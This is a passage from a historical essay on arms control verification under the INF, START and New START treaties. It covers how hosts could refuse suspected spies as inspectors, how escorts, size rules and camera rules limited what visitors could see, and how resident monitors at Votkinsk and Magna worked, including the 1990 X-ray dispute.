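Paragraph 7 let a host have any inspector, including a monitor, removed from the list if it determined that he had violated the inspection rules, had "ever committed a criminal offense" on its territory, had ever received a criminal sentence, or had been expelled. Because espionage is a crime, the host could remove a suspected spy on its own determination that he had committed it, without an indictment or a trial. START replaced the criminal offense ground with one that required an indictment or conviction.

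The INF wording also covered offences in, and expulsions from, "basing countries", the allied states where either side kept missiles. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) lists Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain as the basing countries for American missiles. Those for Soviet missiles were East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

The US Military Liaison Mission had watched the Soviet army in East Germany. The Soviet government could have tried to argue that some former mission officers had committed crimes there, and on the likelier reading of paragraph 3 it could have refused them without that argument. Yet Lajoie and Kelley, who had both served in the mission, were on the first team into Moscow. The Soviet government must have accepted their names, and it almost certainly knew about their past, since both men had walked out of a meeting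 with its senior general in East Germany. This is good evidence that in 1988 it did not regard intelligence experience as a reason to refuse an inspector.

### Following one name through the START lists

Suppose that in 1995 Russia proposes a colonel whom the FBI believes is a serving officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. He has no criminal record and has never been charged in an American court or expelled from the United States.

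If Russia lists a suspected spy as an inspector, the United States has 20 days to reply but no ground for objecting. It must accept him and issue a visa within 30 days of receiving his name. For at least two years after that, he can arrive with any inspection team at 16 hours' notice. The FBI can warn his escorts about him, but the United States cannot keep him out as long as he follows the rules and faces no criminal charges.

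If Russia instead proposes him as a monitor, the United States can object within 20 days without giving a reason, and Russia must delete his name. START would still allow Russia to propose him as an inspector, because a refusal does not count as an expulsion. If the FBI learns of his GRU connection only after the United States has accepted him as a monitor, its suspicion is no longer enough to remove him.

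Suppose Russia proposes one of the 13 diplomats whom the United States expelled from the Soviet consulate in San Francisco in 1986. The United States can refuse him for either list. If its reviewers miss the expulsion and accept him, the United States can still object later on that ground, and Russia has to withdraw him. An expulsion by Britain would have the same effect under the INF Treaty, because Britain was a basing country, but not under START.

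The example also works the other way round. Russia could not refuse an American START inspector just because he had been an attaché in Moscow, unless it or the Soviet Union had expelled him or he met one of the other conditions. (Russia would presumably have counted Soviet expulsions as its own.)

### Immunity and what a host could do about abuse

An inspector suspected of spying was also hard to punish. Both treaties borrowed protections from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which sets out how countries treat each other's diplomats. The host could not arrest, detain or prosecute an inspector, or read his papers and correspondence. Inspection aircraft were inviolable too. Only the inspecting government could waive an inspector's immunity from the courts, and it had to do so expressly.

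Monitors needed further protection because they lived in the host country. Their homes and offices were off limits to the host's officials, and they were exempt from most taxes. According to the START analysis, the negotiators extended the protection to adjoining attics and basements. It did not cover the monitors' operations centre, which the host had a right to visit under escort.

Inspectors and monitors had to obey local law, stay out of the host country's internal affairs and do no business for personal profit. Under START, they could use their visas only for inspections or monitoring. They had immunity throughout their stay, but after they left it covered only acts they had performed as part of their official functions. Recruiting an informant was not one of those functions, so an inspector who had done so could in principle have faced trial if he later returned as a private visitor.

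If a host believed that someone had abused his immunity, the two governments were to consult on whether he had. Under the INF Treaty, they were also to work out together how to prevent a repetition. START instead required the inspecting Party to prevent one, once the two sides had established the abuse. Neither provision named anyone to settle a disagreement, so a government could have stalled the process by denying the abuse.

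Demanding a recall was a stronger remedy, because the host decided for itself whether the person had broken the inspection rules. But hosts have more power over ordinary diplomats. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention lets a government reject a diplomat at any time without giving a reason, and START had no equivalent for inspectors or monitors whom the host had already accepted. The START text does not specify whether a host could have avoided this limit by expelling an accepted inspector and then citing the expulsion as its ground for removing him.

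### What New START kept

New START came into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), and kept the central rule for inspectors. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* lists the same three grounds for refusing a proposed inspector and adds a fourth, which let the host refuse anyone the inspecting Party had previously removed from its list, at the host's request, for breaking the inspection rules. Under START, breaking the rules was a reason to remove an accepted inspector, but not to refuse him if his government proposed him again.

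The two sides had to exchange their first lists within 25 days of the treaty coming into force and issue visas within another 30, so that inspections could begin after 60 days. The treaty capped the number of inspectors at 300, down from 400 under START, and let each side update its list only once every 45 days.

| | INF Treaty | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors allowed on the list | 200 | 400 | 300 |
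| Resident monitors allowed on the list | 200 | 300 | No monitors |
| New inspectors in each change | No separate limit | 30, at most every 21 days | 30, at most every 45 days |
| Grounds for refusing a proposed inspector | None listed | Indictment, conviction or expulsion | The same, or earlier removal for breaking the rules |
| Grounds for refusing a proposed monitor | Any | Any | No monitors |

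New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* hardly changed the rule for removing an accepted inspector. The host still needed an indictment, a conviction, an expulsion or a violation of the inspection rules, and the inspecting Party still had to recall the person promptly. Aircrew lost some protection, because a host could now declare an accepted crew member unacceptable at any time. Because New START had no resident monitors, aircrew were the only people a host could still reject on suspicion alone.

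## Limiting what visiting inspectors could see, carry and record

A host country that had to admit a suspected intelligence officer could still control most of what he saw. Escorts went everywhere with the inspectors, who could enter only certain spaces and carry only approved equipment. Under the INF Treaty, the host took the photographs. Both Moscow and Washington wanted such limits. By the summer of 1987, the prospect of Soviet officers visiting American bases and factories had changed Washington's position on inspection.

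### Giving up "anywhere, anytime" inspection

American negotiators began 1987 with much larger demands. In March they proposed a "permanent presence" of each country's officials in the other and visits to suspect sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*.

By August the administration had retreated. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that Reagan had approved a narrower proposal, which withdrew the demand for continuous inspection of missile production, assembly and maintenance plants and sharply limited short-notice visits to the site of a suspected violation. Officials said the main reason was that American intelligence agencies and European allies did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive Western military facilities. A secondary reason was Moscow's further concession on medium-range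 missiles in July. That probably helped because a complete ban is easier to check than a limit, since a single banned missile proves a violation.

Time called the turnaround extraordinary for Reagan, who had attacked Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty for weak verification. After Moscow dropped its old complaint that inspection was disguised espionage, American officials began to worry about spying at their own sites. Their worry was reasonable, because an unlimited right of inspection would have let Soviet officers choose to inspect laboratories and aircraft plants that had nothing to do with the banned missiles. The final treaty included continuous monitoring at only one plant in each country.

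Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the compromise a week after the signing, in a speech reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against that, but he did not think it was in the American interest to give Soviet inspectors the same access. He argued that the United States could accept the risk because the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews on them or maintain bases for them without being detected.

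This argument worked well for a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. It was weaker for START, because the crews and bases for permitted missiles could also have supported a few hidden ones. Harahan notes that former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate in 1988 that "anyplace, anytime" would probably be the right rule for START. But START only let each side request a visit to an undeclared site, and the host could refuse.

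### Escorts, boundaries and the size rule

The INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, let escorts decide where inspectors could go, except where it specified otherwise. The escorts could stay with a team from its arrival in the country until its departure. The host provided meals, lodging and transport, and site staff joined the escorts at the site. Inspectors had a right to telephone their embassy using the host's telephones, so a careful team would have assumed that the host was listening.

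The arrangement gave inspectors little independence. Tamara McKenna, the Coast Guard linguist, told Harahan that they learned to sit in airports and read, knowing they had no control over when they would leave. But a team of ten could split into groups of two or more at the site, so the host needed enough escorts to follow five groups at once.

The treaty's data memorandum included a map of each site, and inspections were limited to the area inside the mapped boundary. In the spring of 1988 two American colonels, Ronald Forest and Gerald West, visited the listed sites in the United States to check the maps. A misplaced boundary might have opened unrelated buildings to Soviet officers.

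Within the boundary, access depended on size. The rule was meant to let inspectors look anywhere that could hide a banned missile, a missile stage, a launcher or certain support equipment, and nowhere else. For missiles and launchers it worked as follows:

| What the inspectors came across | What they could do |
|---|---|
| A building or container too small to hold a banned item | Look at the outside and measure it |
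| A large space that no banned item could get into | Nothing further, once the host had shown them this |
| A large enclosed room | Look in from the entrance, and go no further if that satisfied them that it held no banned item |
| A banned missile or launcher | Look at the outside and measure it |
| A container that the host said held one banned missile | Look at the outside and measure it, to confirm that it could not hold two |
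| A large container that the host said held no banned missile | Weigh it or look inside |
| A launch canister for a permitted missile, such as the SS-25 | Look at the outside, measure it and use a radiation detector |

These rules protected much of what an intelligence officer would most want to see. He could not open a safe or filing cabinet, or search a communications room with an ordinary door. He could measure the outside of an SS-20 but had no right to look at its guidance system.

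The inspectors could also restrict the host. They could patrol the boundary and put people at the exits, and no vehicle big enough to carry a banned item could leave until they had checked it. Otherwise, a host could have driven a missile out of the back gate while escorts delayed the team at the front.

The two governments had to agree on the smallest item that inspectors could look for, because a smaller item gave them access to more places. Harahan describes this issue as part of a wider disagreement over how the Soviet Union would interpret the treaty. The Senate delayed its final debate until the two sides had exchanged diplomatic notes in May 1988 clarifying nine issues. The notes specified the smallest items and allowed each country to send one team to check the published figures by measuring the other's missiles.

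The launch canister of the permitted SS-25 posed a harder problem, because it could conceal an SS-20. A neutron detector let American inspectors check for SS-20s while the Soviet Union kept nearly all its canisters closed. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. In the summer of 1989 Commander John Williams and a special team took reference readings at one base of each type. Inspectors at a converted base could then compare readings from its canisters with the reference. If a reading differed by more than 50 per cent, the host had to open the canister. Even if all the readings matched, the team could choose one canister at random for the host to open.

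### Equipment and photographs

A team had to show its equipment to the escorts at the airport every time it entered the country. The inspectors watched the examination, which had to satisfy both sides that each item "cannot perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". The host impounded any item that failed and kept it until the team went home. Equipment stored at the airport stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a secure room that neither side could open without the other. This presumably reassured the host that the inspectors would not add a hidden sensor, and the inspectors that the host would not tamper with their scales.

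The approved equipment was simple, and Harahan calls the approach "low" technology. According to him, each American inspector could have two measuring tapes, a plumb bob, a tape for measuring diameters, a flashlight, a compass and a roll of seals that would show tampering. The team shared four portable scales, two Polaroid camera sets and a radiation detector. Simple equipment suited a suspicious host, who could check a tape measure for hidden functions much more easily than a complicated electronic instrument.

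The inspectors carried the cameras but could not use them. If the escorts could not resolve a question about a building or object, the inspectors could ask for a photograph. An escort took it with the inspectors' camera, producing two instant prints, one for each side. Because the film developed on the spot, the host knew what was in the picture before the team left. It also had an identical print to use if the inspecting government later made an accusation.

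When inspectors took measurements, one of them and an escort both signed the figures, which went into the inspection report. At former missile sites, which the host might by then be using for something else, the host took all the measurements itself at the inspectors' request.

Note-taking was the weak point in these limits. At talks in Moscow in March 1988, the two sides agreed that inspectors could carry paper and writing instruments, and the host could not read their notes because the treaty protected their papers. An inspector who could not photograph a workshop could still describe or sketch it on the bus back to the airport. The camera rule denied the visiting government precise, unquestionable images, but it could do much less to stop a trained observer with a good memory from bringing back information.

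### One inspection by the clock

Time limits also restricted the visitors, as in the first American inspection of a Soviet missile base, which Harahan describes. Kelley's team landed in Moscow on the morning of 1 July 1988. After the minimum wait, Kelley told his escorts that he wanted to inspect the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia.

| Step | Limit for an INF baseline inspection | Kelley's team |
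|---|---|---|
| The team names the site | 4 to 48 hours after its estimated arrival in the country | After the four-hour minimum |
| The host brings the team to the site | Within 9 hours | Within the limit, by aircraft and bus |
| The host gives a briefing | Up to 1 hour | About an hour |
| The team inspects | Up to 24 hours, plus up to 8 more if the escort agrees | About 8 hours |
| The team completes its report | Up to 4 hours | Signed at the base; back in Moscow the same day |

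At the briefing, the base commander gave the team a diagram showing the missiles, launchers and support equipment, with the number of each. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time on 2 July. Afterward, Kelley wrote a report in English and Russian recording what the team had counted, and he and the Soviet escort leader, Colonel Ivan Abrosimov, signed two copies.

A team could spend up to 37 hours at the site: one for the briefing, 32 for the inspection and four for the report. Harahan writes that no inspection ran past 24 hours in the first three years of the treaty, although some of the larger Soviet sites took up much more of the 24 hours than Rechitsa did.

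The nine hours of travel time also helped the host. A base commander could use them to lock away papers and move small equipment indoors, which the treaty did not forbid. Removing a group of large missile launchers without leaving any trace would have been much harder. START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* kept the window of 4 to 48 hours for naming the site of a baseline inspection and cut the upper limit to 24 hours for several later types of inspection.

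### What an officer could still learn

An experienced officer could notice plenty even on a strictly controlled visit. The host's diagram showed him how a missile base was laid out. He could walk through its large garages, workshops and storage buildings, which satellites could photograph only from above. He could also judge whether the vehicles were in good repair, how the guards behaved and which of the officers around him made the decisions.

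Sometimes the hosts displayed more than the treaty required. A photograph in Harahan's history shows an American team and its escorts at an SS-20 base in Kansk in March 1989, posing in front of a large map of the local unit's "Battle Path". The map probably traced the unit's combat history. Attachés had once worked hard to collect this kind of detail about Soviet units, though it was hardly secret by 1989.

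The most useful visits were probably to former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25, a newer missile that the treaty did not cover. American officers went onto these working SS-25 bases to confirm that no SS-20 remained. Harahan says only that inspectors might find such a site "of special interest".

Three weeks after the baseline inspections ended, Lajoie said that the United States knew more about Soviet forces and perhaps understood them somewhat better, but he stressed that inspectors went to specific sites for specific information. An American inspector likewise wrote, in an account published by the National Academies Press, that he could visit only the listed places and inspect only the weapons that the treaty covered.

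### Preparing American bases for Soviet visitors

From the start, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were uneasy about Soviet inspectors on American bases. Harahan reports that this was one reason the planners of the On-Site Inspection Agency recommended putting it in the Defense Department.

In March 1988 Lajoie ordered practice inspections at all 31 American INF sites. Forest and the agency's director of operations wanted to postpone them because several team chiefs were unavailable and the logistics were not ready. Lajoie refused, and the first inspection began on 7 April at Greenham Common in England. The mock inspectors made their requests in Russian and usually went over the whole site twice. The exercises tested the measures for protecting secrets at each step.

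Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a former air attaché in Moscow who became a senior escort, thought the exercises were among the wisest things the agency did. They gave the staff at each base some idea of what Soviet visitors would be like. He also thought it was better for the United States to make its mistakes before the treaty came into force, while no Soviet officers were there to benefit from them.

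START inspections put more at risk than INF inspections because START inspectors would visit bombers, submarines and missiles that were staying in service, while the INF sites held weapons that both sides were about to destroy. Even after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) that Russia or another party might use its inspection rights as a cover for illegal intelligence activity.

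The Defense Department told the committee that it would apply what it had learned from the INF inspections. It would train American escorts in counterintelligence, strictly control the Russian teams' contacts and movements, and examine their equipment and personal baggage. Mock inspections would help each facility decide what it needed to hide. By September 1992 the inspection agency had carried out more than 60 mock inspections and assistance visits at START sites, with help from the Air Force and Navy.

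Each military service also had to write a plan for protecting information at its own sites. The committee was more confident in the Air Force's counterintelligence office, which had worked on earlier treaties, than in the Naval Investigative Service, which had much less experience. This gap was significant because the Navy's missile submarines were among the most secret weapons START covered.

The Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program advised bases and defence contractors on security before an inspection. Part of its job was to stop them from protecting information that didn't need it, which saved contractors money. This probably also made inspections easier, because inspectors become suspicious when a host covers up everything.

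The mock inspections also broke down some barriers between the US military services. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who then headed the inspection agency, said in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995) that even visits by the US Army and Air Force to a submarine facility had been "anathema" until the mock inspections began. By 1995, Russian, Ukrainian, Belarusian and Kazakh inspectors could go there, but journalists could not watch them work. Govan acknowledged that foreign inspectors would see some things that the American public would not, and said the governments did not want this information to reach other countries.

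### Special access visits and company secrets

START also let each side request a "special access visit" to a place not on the treaty's list. In principle, Russia could ask to see any facility in the United States, including a private factory. These visits were what remained of the "anywhere, anytime" idea. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the host could take time to prepare the site before agreeing, negotiate the scope of each visit, offer another way to settle the concern, or refuse.

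The Pentagon issued guidance for military sites and defence contractors on how to respond to a request to visit. Officials would first quickly check whether the site housed any sensitive work, and the government would then decide whether to let the inspectors in. Russian inspectors who asked to visit an aircraft plant, for example, might have received a tour of one building after the company had covered or removed unrelated equipment. They might also have received an offer of documents, or nothing.

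The committee worried that firms with no defence contracts, which would have had no experience of such visits, might lose trade secrets. The administration replied that it did not expect a request for such a visit. If one came, it would consult the company and arrange the visit only if the company agreed, in keeping with constitutional protections. The State Department promised in August 1992 that the government would have formal procedures before START came into force, and that these would consider both companies' commercial interests and national security.

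These safeguards made special access visits a weak tool against a determined cheater, who could delay a visit and then refuse it. A refusal would still have been informative, and might have prompted the other side to watch the site more closely by satellite. But it would not have proved a violation, since the United States itself intended to keep the right to refuse for innocent reasons.

Security precautions could also be expensive. The Pentagon told each of its agencies to prepare for special access visits "to the degree it believes prudent". The committee thought this instruction might be too vague and that some facilities might spend heavily to guard against a visit that nobody would request.

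Washington had protected some of its programmes during the negotiations by asking for less verification. The executive branch told the committee that it had considered avoiding intrusive inspections of heavy bombers, and keeping its freedom to operate the aircraft, more important than better monitoring. It also dropped its demand for monitors at plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, in exchange for Soviet concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers. Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, conceded that START as signed gave less confidence than the earlier American proposal would have that Russia was not secretly making extra mobile missiles.

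### Soviet precautions

Much less is public about how the Soviet Union prepared its bases. It held mock inspections of its own in 1988, according to Harahan, and renovated or built living quarters for the American teams at many sites. This was hospitable, but it also kept the visitors together in places the host had chosen. For most inspection flights, both countries waived the usual rule that a local navigator be on board, but the Soviet Union put its own navigators on American cargo flights from Moscow to Izhevsk, the airport for Votkinsk.

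Soviet caution was clearest in the negotiations, where Moscow resisted the American demand for monitors at rocket motor plants until Washington dropped it. START also banned measures that would conceal weapons from satellites, but exempted "cover or concealment practices" at bases for long-range missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the treaty did not define either kind of concealment. A Russian base commander who covered some equipment could therefore have argued that he was following normal practice.

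### Reported failures

The breakdowns mentioned in the committee's public report were two delays to American INF teams, caused by quarrels or poor coordination among the new states that had replaced the Soviet Union, not by spying. The inspectors were vulnerable to such delays because they relied on the host for all transport.

The committee does not describe any case of an inspector smuggling in a device or breaking away from his escorts. But its public report is a short summary of a classified one of more than 160 pages, which discussed counterintelligence in detail, so the omission is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The former Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went further in a passage of his memoirs that Harahan quotes, writing that nobody had yet complained that inspections had compromised their security. Shevardnadze had helped to negotiate the INF Treaty and wanted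 more agreements like it, so he had reason to play down any problems. Still, the Soviet military had opposed much of what he did and could have used a serious American abuse against him.

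## Hosting foreign monitors for years at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 monitors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Escorts and time limits worked well against inspectors who left after a day or two, because a base could postpone a sensitive delivery until they had gone, but a factory could not postpone deliveries for 13 years. Monitors living at the site would learn what an ordinary week looked like and notice when something changed. They would also get to know local people, and that risk helps explain why the host could freely refuse a proposed monitor.

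### Why these two plants

The United States pressed particularly hard for resident monitors, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Ritter's *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* traces the idea to a stage of the talks when Moscow still hoped to keep some SS-20s and American negotiators wanted people outside the Votkinsk factory to count new missiles. Once Moscow agreed to give up the SS-20 completely, there seemed to be no new missiles left to count.

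In November 1987, a few weeks before the signing, the Soviet side disclosed that one stage of the permitted SS-25 was almost identical to one of the SS-20's. The Votkinsk plant would keep assembling SS-25s, so the negotiators hurriedly put resident monitoring back into the treaty. Ritter contradicts himself about which stage it was, naming the second in this essay and the first in a later one. Harahan says it was the first, and his measurements support that, because the second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

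Votkinsk, a city of 100,000 near the Ural Mountains, was closed to foreigners. Magna, a town of 22,000 west of Salt Lake City, was chosen mainly because the Soviet Union wanted equal treatment. The Hercules company had stopped making Pershing II rocket motors there in June 1987, and the United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. But the plant belonged to a larger complex that made motors for the MX and Trident, two of the main American long-range missiles. Neither country's monitors could enter the plant they were monitoring.

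| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the plant | Assembling SS-25s, and formerly SS-20s | Making rocket motors, formerly including the Pershing II's |
| First resident team, July 1988 | 24 Americans under Colonel Douglas Englund | 22 Soviet monitors under Colonel Anatoly Samarin |
| Perimeter | 4.7 kilometres | About two miles (3.2 kilometres) |
| Imaging equipment | CargoScan, an X-ray system | None, by Soviet choice |
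| Permanent housing | Dormitories just outside the plant | Apartments in West Jordan, about eight miles away |

### What the monitors checked

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required Soviet officials at Votkinsk to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to be an SS-20, or its longest stage, before it reached the gate. The monitors could measure and weigh every vehicle, and those that were too small or too light could drive on. If Soviet officials said a large vehicle held no missile, they had to demonstrate that.

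Railcars that did hold a missile caused most of the difficulty, because the SS-25 and SS-20 had canisters of similar size and weight and travelled in similar railcars. The SS-25 had three stages rather than the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's. The monitors had to X-ray or open the canister to see either difference.

The monitors could open eight canisters of their choosing each year. This was an imperfect deterrent. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year, they would have had a one in ten chance of opening a particular canister that held an SS-20. The treaty therefore also let them X-ray every missile that left.

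The X-ray system took almost two years to arrive. Ritter recalls that the first monitors had little more than clipboards and measuring tapes, and squeezed into the railcars beside the canisters to take measurements. Four people worked each shift, one as duty officer. The monitors patrolled the perimeter in pairs, and over the first year added traffic lights, video cameras and infrared sensors that measured passing vehicles.

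The treaty also allowed rail scales, but Ritter and Harahan disagree about what happened to them. Ritter writes that the Americans discarded them because they were too complicated to maintain, while Harahan writes that the United States decided not to install them. Both accounts could be true if the decision came after trials, and American officers had watched a test of the scales at the plant in the spring of 1988.

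Samarin's monitors in Utah had a simpler job. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the Hercules plant each week, and any that could hold a Pershing II first stage had to use a single road past the Soviet post. The monitors measured large cargoes with a tape and a fixed rod. A cargo counted as suspicious if it was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length limit to 3.25 metres.

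Monitoring at Votkinsk gave Washington a valuable running count of the SS-25 missiles the factory shipped, although the INF Treaty did not limit the SS-25. The count came from a report that the American team leader had to give his Soviet escorts each month, stating how many vehicles had left with a missile or a large missile stage on board. The Soviet government had agreed to the report and kept a copy, so this was clearly accepted collection rather than espionage.

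### Contractors as monitors

Former attachés ran the American post at Votkinsk, but most of its staff were civilians. A planning group under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel had recommended using contractors in December 1987, partly because Daniel had been told to keep the new agency small. In June 1988 the Hughes Technical Services Company won a contract worth $1.8 million. The company could supply up to 23 of the 30 people there, and its first employees arrived in mid-August.

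They included civil engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists, physician assistants and chefs. They were also inspectors under the treaty, with the same immunity as the officers. In a letter that Harahan prints, Phyllis Sanders, a nurse from an American trauma centre who joined them in February 1991, wrote that everyone took 12-hour shifts watching the gate. The site commander, his deputy and a few treaty specialists from OSIA led the team and dealt with Soviet officials.

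The arrangement made the American presence less military, although Hughes's parent company was a defence contractor. Lajoie had selected his team chiefs for their judgement, but the arrangement also brought in people whom OSIA had not selected that way. One was Justin Lifflander, a mechanic and school bus driver at the US Embassy in Moscow who had wanted to be a spy since boyhood. According to *A Tale of Love and Friendship*, a Moscow Times review of his memoir, he wrote to the CIA at 14, and the agency replied that it did not take schoolchildren.

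Harahan's chapter on the two posts mentions that Ritter and Stuart O'Neill helped keep track of the equipment for Votkinsk, but not the counterintelligence work that Ritter describes. Ritter and O'Neill may well have done both.

### Life under escort

The treaty let resident monitors travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure and with their escorts' permission. The host country could send escorts with them whenever it thought this necessary. A monitor who went into town to look at another factory was therefore breaking the rules.

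Votkinsk could feel very confined. Sanders described 30 people living on about two and a half acres. They had to request any trip a full day ahead, and the Soviet side, and later the Russian side, often refused. When they did go out, they had escorts and could not wander off. Still, she attended an Easter service at an Orthodox church and had dinner with officials at a country house. She also spent much of her time studying local hospitals and writing assessments of them, in case the Americans needed treatment there.

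Ritter remembers much more contact. He writes that the Americans lived among the townspeople and followed Gorbachev's reforms through conversation and the local Communist Party newspaper. Timing may partly explain the difference. When Ritter arrived in June 1988, the team was living in a hotel in the city and travelling 15 kilometres by bus to the plant. By April 1989 the Americans had moved into dormitories at the gate, where Sanders later lived.

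Ritter's experience shows that a resident monitor could learn a lot without breaking a rule. In 1991 he published an article on the factory's attempts to convert to civilian production, using local publications and some of his team's reports. The Defense Department objected to his use of the reports because the treaty forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without permission from their own government, not the host. This rule kept information out of print but did not stop monitors from passing it to Washington.

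In Utah, the Soviet monitors had a swimming pool and a tennis court, and they received many invitations. They spoke to service clubs, attended sports events and answered questions at a Unitarian church. The Utah State Historical Society's *The United States On-Site Inspection Agency Records, 1988-1992* describes many such educational and civic events. The Soviet team chief chose which invitations to accept, and OSIA staff drove the monitors to the events and stayed with them. In the first summer, OSIA did not allow visits to private homes, where escorts would have found it harder to follow a conversation.

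Each government had an incentive to be reasonable, because its own people were living under the other's rules. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked how their colleagues in Utah were being treated. Englund and George Connell, the Marine colonel who alternated with him as commander, frequently flew to Magna between tours so they could answer from first-hand knowledge.

### What the KGB and the FBI did

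The local KGB assumed that all 30 Americans at Votkinsk were spies, according to *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, a Moscow Times review of Lifflander's memoir. It could easily watch them because escorts could go with them almost everywhere. Lifflander recounts that many of the escorts were young women with language degrees whom the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired in a rush. The escorts also quietly watched for signs of intelligence gathering, according to Kirkus Reviews' *How Not to Become a Spy*, which also reviews the memoir.

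One of these escorts was Lifflander's future wife. The newspaper's review says that she was supposed to watch him for the KGB, while Kirkus Reviews says only that she may have been doing so. The KGB began to suspect he was an intelligence officer after he dug into the basement walls of an American building out of boredom, looking for a hidden microphone. Connecticut Public's *A Conversation About Russia, the Cold War, and Espionage* (2015) describes him as a suspected agent whom the KGB followed everywhere.

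This account comes only from one man's comic memoir, and he had good reason to make the surveillance entertaining. The general picture is still believable, because the plant made some of the country's most important missiles and it would have been strange for the KGB to ignore 30 foreigners at the gate. The treaty did not forbid escorts to report what they saw. But it gave the monitors' living quarters the same protection as a diplomat's home, so hiding a microphone in a bedroom would have violated it.

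Relationships like the couple's could not have developed during a one-day inspection. Lifflander writes that at least half a dozen marriages began at the Votkinsk post, and that some people joked that INF stood for "International Nuptial Foundation". A counterintelligence officer would have seen each romance as a possible recruitment by either side. Lifflander does not report that any of them led to espionage.

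Much less is public about what the FBI did in Utah, apart from Ritter's recollection of working with its Salt Lake City office. The Hercules company gave its employees security training before the monitors came. Lajoie told local reporters that American escorts would always be with the visitors, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". Harahan does not mention wiretaps, informants or FBI agents following the monitors, but his chapter on the two posts does not discuss KGB surveillance at Votkinsk either, so the omission is weak evidence about what the FBI did.

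### The X-ray dispute of 1990

CargoScan was the most intrusive equipment at either post. A cable pulled each railcar between a powerful X-ray source and a detector, and American operators used the image to measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The treaty gave the monitors the right to install "non-damaging image producing equipment" and to image the contents of any canister that held a missile. According to Harahan, Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed imaging devices during the Geneva talks.

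The Americans could not exercise the right until the two sides agreed on how. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to put up the building. In December 1989 the two governments signed a Memorandum of Agreement with detailed rules for both posts, including requirements for CargoScan. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready by February. The delay had put them under pressure at home, where Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited it as evidence that the treaty could not be verified.

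In late February, Soviet officials objected to storing images on magnetic tape, to the procedures for operating the system jointly and to the X-ray safety arrangements. Lifflander, who was working at the gate, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviet side worried about how X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images would reveal. The objection to tape probably came from the worry about design details, because specialists in the United States could study a recording for as long as they liked. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection by citing the treaty and the new memorandum, but did not persuade the Soviet officials.

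On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans took their usual measurements, and the lights failed briefly while they were inside the car. Peterson then asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused, and both sides agreed to move the car into a heated inspection building while their governments talked.

It stayed there for eight days while Americans and Soviet guards watched it together. Two newspaper columnists reported that the guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. Lifflander writes that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone and put them on the floor to throw a foam football around with the monitors. The Defence Ministry was charging the factory for late delivery, and the factory's managers told the Americans that the bill had reached $27,000 and, half joking, asked them to contribute.

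On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the car was leaving without a scan. Peterson declared that they were denying the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked to see inside the canister, under the clause that allowed eight openings a year. The Soviets removed the lid. By flashlight, the Americans saw three stages, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25, and the railcar left. Two more cars carrying missiles followed that day. The Americans inspected them by hand, and Harahan does not say that anyone opened their canisters.

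Secretary of State James Baker protested to Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, and each government sent a delegation to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the joint commission for treaty disputes, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry led the Soviets. After five days they agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns but still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum allowed. CargoScan was scanning missiles by the end of March. Harahan does not list the changes, so it is unclear whether the Americans could keep the tapes.

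The official and personal accounts disagree about how serious the incident was. Lifflander writes that the Americans called it an "ambiguity", not a violation. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, shows that the US government's 1993 compliance report listed it among Soviet violations. Lifflander may be remembering a softer statement from the time, but his wording does not match Peterson's declaration or the later report. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate, thought none of the listed INF violations, including this one, had any military significance. He attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

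He seems right about the military effect. Two missiles may have left without anyone looking inside their canisters, but a few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the balance in Europe. But the dispute was about more than procedure. To enforce the ban, the Americans needed to know how many stages a missile had or how long its second stage was. To find out without opening the canister, they used a machine that imaged the inside of one of the newest Soviet strategic missiles, which an intelligence analyst would have wanted to see even without a treaty.

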